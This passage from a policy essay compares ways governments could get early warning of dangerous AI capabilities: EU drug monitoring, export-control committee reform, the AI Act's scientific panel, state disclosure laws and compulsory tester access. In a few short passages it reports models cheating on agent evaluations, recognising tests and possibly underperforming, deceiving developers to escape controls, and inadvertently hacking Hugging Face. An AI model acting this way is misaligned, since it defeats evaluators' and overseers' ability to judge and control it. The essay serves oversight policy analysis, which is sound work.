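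Two companies reached these findings separately within months of each other, which weakens the case for keeping them secret for long. Other developers, including foreign ones, may be able to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to accept this. Both had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

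### What a test result leaves open

The cryptography case also shows a limit of benchmarks. Testers normally know the answers to their questions, so nobody could have written a question whose answer was an undiscovered weakness in a standard cipher. The companies found the weaknesses because their researchers set the models to work on real cryptography and checked the results. A government laboratory could do the same, but it would need many expert hours and a lot of computing for each field, and it would still have to choose the fields. The public cannot tell whether the NSA's secret benchmark includes this kind of open-ended work.

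A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence that it cannot do a task than success is that it can. Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and testers try 50 times. The chance that they see no success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If users later make 10,000 attempts, they should expect about 100 successes. Testers could improve their chances with more attempts, better tools or a more skilful prompt, but they cannot know whether they have found the best prompt. A good evaluation therefore gives a minimum for what the model can do, and people outside government may find after release that it can do more.

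High scores can mislead as well. NIST's staff have written about models that cheat in evaluations of AI agents, and so score well without the ability being tested. A model may also have the ability but be little help to a criminal, as it was to the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. NIST is now consulting on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and without it. Comments are due by 22 February 2027. Uplift is closer to what officials want to know, but measuring it is slow. The novices had eight weeks in the laboratory, while the June order gives the government at most 30 days.

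Test results can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Good behaviour in such a scenario is poor evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. The problem is most serious for tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it follows harmful instructions, but it could also affect tests of ability if a model performed below its best. More realistic tests reduce the problem, but testers can't rule it out from scores alone.

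Finally, a review before release does not cover the time a model spends inside the company. Developers use their newest models for their own research, sometimes for months, and may never release some of them. Accidents can happen during this internal use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent it.

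CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models show that a government can learn about a model before its release if the company cooperates. But the 30-day period in the June order is counted back from the date when a developer plans to share a model with trusted partners, so it never starts if the developer has no such plan. The government learned of the cryptographic weaknesses because two companies looked for them and decided to report them. The order would not have required them to do either.

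## Designs that would rely less on industry

A government that wants to depend less on what companies choose to look for and report needs other sources of information, or at least a way to check what companies say. European drug officials have always worked without producers' help, because the people who make new street drugs do not report them.

### How Europe finds new drugs

A new psychoactive substance is a drug that the main United Nations drug treaties do not cover but that may threaten public health. Chemists often design one by slightly altering a banned molecule, so that the product has a similar effect but is still legal. Varì, Mannocchi and colleagues (2020), in *New Psychoactive Substances*, trace the European Union's system for dealing with these drugs back to 1997. It has three steps:

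1. Early warning. Police, customs officers or a laboratory come across an unfamiliar substance. Their country sends the details to the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) and to Europol, the EU's police agency. EUDA notifies the other countries and begins to monitor the substance.
2. Risk assessment. If the substance causes concern, EUDA writes an initial report. The European Commission then has two weeks to request a full assessment, which EUDA must deliver within six weeks.
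3. Control. The Commission can propose adding the substance to the EU's legal definition of a drug. The European Parliament and the member governments have two months to accept or reject this, and national authorities then have six months to bring the substance under control.

The EU passed legislation replacing the original deadlines with these shorter ones. The EMCDDA, as the agency was then called, described the legislation in *New legislation published today to bring faster response to new drugs*.

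The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) gets its information from people who encounter the drugs or their effects. It works with forensic and toxicological laboratories, and uses data from hospital emergencies, city wastewater, residues in used syringes and services that test drugs for users. If smugglers get a drug past customs, the agency may still learn of it when a user arrives in hospital.

The EUDA was monitoring 1,050 substances at the end of 2025, 50 of them new that year, according to its *European Drug Report 2026* (2026). In 2024, national authorities found about 400 previously reported substances on the market. They counted 55 tonnes in seizures and imports, a record for the fifth year in a row.

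Most of the substances never become a large problem. The authorities found only about 400 of the roughly 1,000 then on the watch list, and five substances made up almost 90% of the weight found. An export control list with a similar record would produce many false alarms. False alarms do little harm here, because a notification only tells other laboratories what to look for, and a ban requires a separate decision based on more evidence.

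The whole process can still take a long time. The table follows 2-MMC, a stimulant related to mephedrone, using dates from EUDA (2025), European Commission (2025) and EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* (2026).

| Date | What happened to 2-MMC |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Already on the EU market, according to seizure data |
| 14 March 2014 | Customs officers in Stockholm seized about 100 grams of powder |
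| 8 May 2014 | The agency formally notified it as a new substance |
| 4 April 2025 | Initial report |
| May 2025 | Risk assessment |
| 14 October 2025 | The Commission adopted a directive to control it |
| 12 January 2026 | The directive took effect |
| 12 July 2026 | Deadline for national laws |

Notification of 2-MMC took eight weeks. Officials then watched the drug for almost 11 years before the initial report, and the steps from that report to EU control took nine months. The long wait was not necessarily a mistake, because seizures from 2022 to 2024 suggested that 2-MMC had only recently become more available, according to the Council of the EU. Officials also do not always wait for many victims. They controlled 4-BMC, a related stimulant, on the same day as 2-MMC, although nobody had reported a non-fatal poisoning with confirmed exposure to it.

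EUDA warns that the system may also miss small local trends until they have caused serious harm. Producers respond to each ban by designing another drug. HHC, a compound similar to the active ingredient of cannabis, came under international control in December 2025, and close relatives are now on sale as replacements. After China banned the whole nitazene family of opioids in July 2025, another family, the orphines, became a likely substitute. Five member states had linked 18 deaths to orphines by January 2026.

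Banning whole families of molecules makes evasion harder, but it may also cover harmless or useful ones. Russia raised this objection to the wide definition of Novichoks. Varì and colleagues recount that the Netherlands rejected family-wide bans in 2012 because some of the compounds might have had medical uses. In July 2025 the country adopted such a ban on cathinones, the group that includes 2-MMC.

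### Where the comparison with AI fails

A chemist can identify the molecule in a bag of seized powder without asking the manufacturer. Outsiders cannot examine a closed AI model this way, because it runs on the developer's computers and they see only its answers. If the developer uses the model only internally, outsiders do not see even the answers.

The drug system also detects substances only after someone has started to sell them. This is tolerable for drugs because users need fresh supplies, so a late ban can still reduce the harm. Synthetic cannabinoids became scarcer in Europe after China restricted them in 2021, although some production has since moved to Europe. A late ban would do less to restrict an AI model whose weights have been published, because its users never need a new supply.

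Speed and measurement are further problems. Controlling 2-MMC took nine months from the initial report, which was quick, but in 2025 the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete was doubling in less than nine months. Laboratories also agree on how to identify a molecule, but there are no widely accepted criteria for measuring how well a model can attack computer systems. Unlike a molecule's potency, a model's capability can also increase when someone writes a better prompt.

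Two features of the drug system would still be useful for AI. First, it separates notices, which are easy to issue, from bans, which are more burdensome. Second, it has a network of observers who deal with the consequences. For AI, these might include companies that investigate cyberattacks, banks that see new kinds of fraud, and sellers of synthetic DNA that receive suspicious orders. Many of these observers are businesses too, but they did not make the model under suspicion and have less reason to protect its reputation. They would be best at noticing misuse of models already in circulation, while identifying dangers inside an AI company would require a different source of information.

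### Changing who sits on the committees

The most modest reform would keep the advisory committees of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) but change their membership. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who criticised BIS over foundational technologies in 2022, introduced it in the House in April 2026 as the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (H.R. 8284). Each committee's seats would be "equally divided" between national security experts, academics and technical specialists from industry. Members would serve for three years and meet at least once every 120 days.

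BIS would need eight committees, including one on emerging and foundational technologies and one on computing that covers AI. At least once a year, each would have to send an assessment of its field, with recommendations, to four departments and two congressional committees. Congress would also receive the minutes of every meeting.

Representative Michael McCaul told colleagues that the advisory boards had been "made up solely of industry voices" (McCaul's office, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026). That is not true of the present committee on emerging technology, where six of the ten members listed in March 2026 worked at universities. An equal split among academics, industry and national security experts would cut the academics' share of that committee from 60% to 33%, but industry's only from 40% to 33%. National security experts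 would gain the most, but the bill does not define the term, so a retired officer employed by a weapons manufacturer might qualify.

The yearly assessments may therefore matter more than the seats. Congress could compare them with what BIS later controlled, and researchers could score the predictions if Congress released them. Without a written forecast, nobody can tell whether a committee missed a danger or saw it and lost the argument.

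A committee like this could easily run short of independent experts. A few companies hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, and the existing committee pays its members nothing and requires a high security clearance. Congress could help by letting BIS hire more specialists. Another bill, H.R. 7003, would let the bureau appoint "highly qualified experts", and passed the same House committee 42 to 2, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

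Outsiders can check some claims without inside knowledge, as they did with the definition of intrusion software, but they cannot judge an unreleased product this way.

Secrecy would be a problem even with good members. The bill would require members to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering "policy deliberations", so a member whose warning BIS ignored could not tell the public. Sending minutes to Congress would partly make up for this, because some lawmakers could then learn of the warning.

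Both the equal split and the minutes are already in doubt. The House committee approved an amended bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April. McCaul's version for the annual defence bill, offered in June as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), still names the three kinds of expert but drops the words "equally divided" and the duty to send minutes to Congress. BIS could comply with it by appointing one academic, one security expert and ten people from industry.

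Senators Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a companion bill in June (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, from Cramer's office, highlights the new committees, three-year terms and non-disclosure agreements, but includes no promise of an equal split.

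The House passed the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had voted on 14 July not to end debate on whether to take up its own version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Even if an amendment is offered, it may not be adopted. H.R. 8284 and its companion will lapse if Congress does not pass them before the session ends in early January 2027.

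The House text provides no money either. If each of the eight committees cost as much as the present one on emerging technology ($27,498 a year), the total would be about $220,000 a year. The government could easily afford that amount, but it would not pay for much research.

### Experts who can start an inquiry

The European Union's AI Act gives independent experts a formal way to prompt an investigation. It creates a scientific panel, which can have up to 60 members under the Commission's rules. Members must have current expertise, be independent of AI developers and publish a declaration of their interests, whereas private-sector members of the BIS committee represent their companies.

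The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The alert must include a contact at the developer, the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or require the developer to reduce the risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

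An alert could bring in a small, efficient model that the Act's compute threshold misses. The experts also do not have to wait for a politician to request a study, whereas the staff of the US Office of Technology Assessment usually had to.

The panel's weakness is its limited access to information. Its members can read papers and test public models, but their independence keeps them out of the companies where new abilities first appear. The Act partly addresses this by letting the panel ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf. But the panel must explain why it needs the information, which is hard to do for a test result that nobody outside the company knows exists.

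Requiring independence may also exclude some of the best-informed people, since AI companies employ many leading researchers and fund others. A panel of 60 can cope with this better than a committee of ten. Some members can contribute knowledge of biology, computer security or testing methods without having worked on a large model. Former employees could also help, if they have given up their shares and other financial ties.

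The Act lets the Commission take these steps after an alert but does not require any of them. In the drug system, the agency's initial report at least starts a two-week period in which the Commission can request a risk assessment. Requiring the Commission to publish a reasoned reply, with dangerous details removed, would make alerts harder to ignore and leave a record of false alarms.

So far, there is almost no record by which to judge alerts. The Commission could not enforce the rules for large models until August 2026, and Article 90, which governs alerts, does not require it to publish them. Outsiders may therefore be unable to assess even a useful alert.

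### Making companies disclose more

American states have tried to get information directly from AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

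New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

How much an incident report reveals depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53 counts catastrophic harm, as well as deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

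SB 53's definition of an incident does not fit laboratory discoveries well, because it mainly covers things that have gone wrong. The cryptographic discoveries hurt nobody, so the law would probably not have required an incident report on them, and it may not have required one on the Hugging Face hack either. For early warning, governments also need reports of models succeeding at something new.

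Another duty in SB 53 is better suited to early warning. Large developers must summarize for the state their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The duty covers models that a developer doesn't plan to release, unlike the federal review created in June 2026. However, developers still do the assessments and write the summaries themselves.

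A developer that wanted to hide a danger could leave it out of its reports or avoid running the test that would reveal it. The main protection is that employees may know about the danger. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who saw an alarming result might not be protected.

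Companies may reasonably worry that a frightened employee will leak trade secrets or the details of an attack. The law reduces this risk by protecting reports to officials and managers, who can investigate without publishing anything. Rewards might bring in more reports, and Congress is considering them for export violations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 1 to approve H.R. 6322, which would create a whistleblower incentive programme under the export control law.

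Audits could catch omissions without requiring anyone to risk a career. An auditor with access to internal test records could compare them with what the company told the state. But auditors who depend on a developer for fees may hesitate to offend it, and few people outside the companies have the skill to do the work. A regulator could choose the auditor and bill the developer, which would address the conflict of interest but not the shortage of skilled auditors. Illinois does not require audits until 2028, which gives audit firms time to recruit but leaves the models of 2026 and 2027 unaudited under its law.

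More disclosure could also produce the information capture that Wagner described, in which officials receive more documents than they can read. The drug agency avoids this partly because a first notification needs only a few facts about a substance. AI companies could report new dangerous abilities on a short standard form that gives the test, the result, the date and who has access to the model. Officials could then ask for the full file in the few cases that worried them.

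SB 53 exempts the incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank and keeps details from attackers, but for now it also prevents outsiders from telling how many incidents companies have reported or how quickly they reported them.

### Testers with a legal right of access

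The American and British testing institutes see unreleased models because developers let them. A law could make this access a right. To be of much use, the law would have to start access when a developer begins using a model internally, include a version without safeguards, and specify how long testers can keep it.

The length of access affects what testers can find. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in only 1% of attempts, testers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. They may also need to repeat this for each task and each promising way of prompting the model. A developer that granted access for only a week could comply with the law and still prevent a thorough test.

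The European Commission already has a version of this right. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

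This power is better suited to checking a suspicion than to finding an unexpected danger, because the Commission needs a reason to investigate before it tests. The Act also mainly governs models that developers place on the European market, and it is less clear how far it applies to a model that an American company uses only internally.

Developers can fairly object that every additional person with access to a model's weights makes theft more likely. Stolen weights could do far more damage than a late evaluation. Testers can reduce the risk by working on the developer's computers instead of taking a copy, but then the company may be able to see their questions and train the next model on them. Moving the weights to a secure government facility probably isn't worth the risk for most tests, but it may be for the most sensitive questions.

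The other large obstacle is the cost of a capable testing centre. Developers could fund it through a fee, as long as the government set the amount and developers could not withdraw the money after an unwelcome result. Salaries would still be a problem, because the government would be competing with AI companies for staff and might train people who soon left to join them.

Compulsion could also make companies less helpful. Their engineers know how to get the best performance from a model, and a hostile developer might provide access without any advice. Governments can keep the present agreements and use the legal power only when a developer refuses or delays. Even if governments never used the power, testers would no longer risk losing access by publishing something the company disliked.

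### Controls that expire

None of these sources will give officials certainty, so they also need a way to act on a reasonable suspicion without committing themselves for years. BIS created one in 2012, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List called 0Y521, where Y stands for the letter of any of the list's five product groups. It is for items that no existing entry covers and that the government wants to control, either because they offer a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign policy reasons. Exporters need a licence for every country except Canada.

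A listing lasts one year. BIS can normally extend it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant group of allies. BIS has used the category only a few times. The AI case, a control on geospatial imagery software, lapsed after three years without allied agreement.

The expiry worked as intended, since a control without allied support did not stay on the list through neglect. But the outcome depended on whether other governments agreed, not on whether the software was dangerous. BIS did not have to publish an assessment of what the control had prevented or cost. A similar expiry rule for AI could make renewal depend on new evidence, such as a government test of the listed model or a comparison with freely available ones.

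A three-year control could also become outdated before it expires. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows about 23-fold in three years (2^4.5), and a limit that described the most capable models at the start would soon cover ordinary ones. The same trend gives growth of about 70% over six months, so a six-month control would be much less likely to become outdated.

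The Commerce Department acted faster in June 2026, when it restricted two Anthropic models with an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that certain exports need a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

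The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It withdrew the controls less than three weeks later, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). The restriction proved temporary only because the Commerce Secretary chose to end it.

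H.R. 8284 would limit such letters. Senator Cramer's office says they would end within 60 days unless BIS published the restriction. The House text is weaker, because the 60 days begin when BIS issues a licence under the letter. If BIS refused every application, a secret letter could remain in force indefinitely. Counting the 60 days from the day BIS sends the letter would close this gap.

Even a short control can be expensive for a company, since some of Anthropic's customers may have gone to competitors while its models were offline. European lawmakers have tried to limit this kind of cost in drug law. *Mapping novel psychoactive substances policy in the EU* describes a 2013 Commission proposal for temporary bans of up to 12 months on suspect substances, with different treatment for low, moderate and severe risks. For AI, a moderate step might restrict only the dangerous function or only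 unverified users' access, while testers examined the rest of the model.

A temporary listing would be of little use once a model's weights are public. It has to begin before publication, so officials must first receive an alert, a disclosure or a test result.

### Checking what companies know

All these designs still need industry's knowledge. Company engineers know how a model behaves when it fails, which customers depend on it and whether a proposed limit would cover ordinary products. Excluding them would lead to more mistakes like the original control on intrusion software. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is already engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement, and proposes ways to keep the burden on exporters manageable.

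How officials can check a company's claim depends on the claim. Any competent researcher can test whether a legal definition covers harmless work, and a government laboratory can test whether a model has a particular ability. If a company argues that foreign rivals sell the same product, officials can visit the rivals, as BIS staff did in China in 2015. To check claims about lost sales, officials need audited accounts. The hardest claim to check is that a company has found nothing dangerous. Officials then need employees who are free to speak, auditors who can read the test records, or testers who can look for dangers themselves.

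The table applies the five tests to each design. Most entries for AI are judgements about how a design would work, since only the drug system has a long record.

| Design | Early enough to act? | Precise? | Used? | Misses and false alarms | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU drug warning system | Quick notice, but only after a drug is on the market; control can take years | Yes, names a molecule or a family | Yes, since 1997 | Misses some local trends; false alarms cost little | Laboratories, customs, police and hospitals |
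| Rebalanced committees | Possibly, if members look beyond existing products | Can be, since members advise on technical limits | Not yet law; advice would not bind BIS | Yearly assessments could make both countable | Members' knowledge, including industry's |
| EU scientific panel | Possibly, but members see few unreleased models | Yes, names a model and a risk | Too new to judge | May miss abilities known only inside companies | Research, public models and requests through the Commission |
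| State disclosure laws | Incident reports come late; summaries of internal risks may come before release | Depends on what the company writes | In force in California; New York and Illinois follow in 2027 | Miss what companies omit or never test | Companies, with employees and auditors as a check |
| Testers with legal access | Yes, if access starts with internal use | Yes, gives a test result for a particular model | EU power enforceable since August 2026; US and British access is voluntary | Miss abilities that nobody thinks to test | The government's own tests |
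| Temporary listing | Yes, once somebody has raised the alarm | Yes, names an item or sets a technical limit | Rarely | Cannot find a danger, but limits the cost of a false alarm | None of its own |
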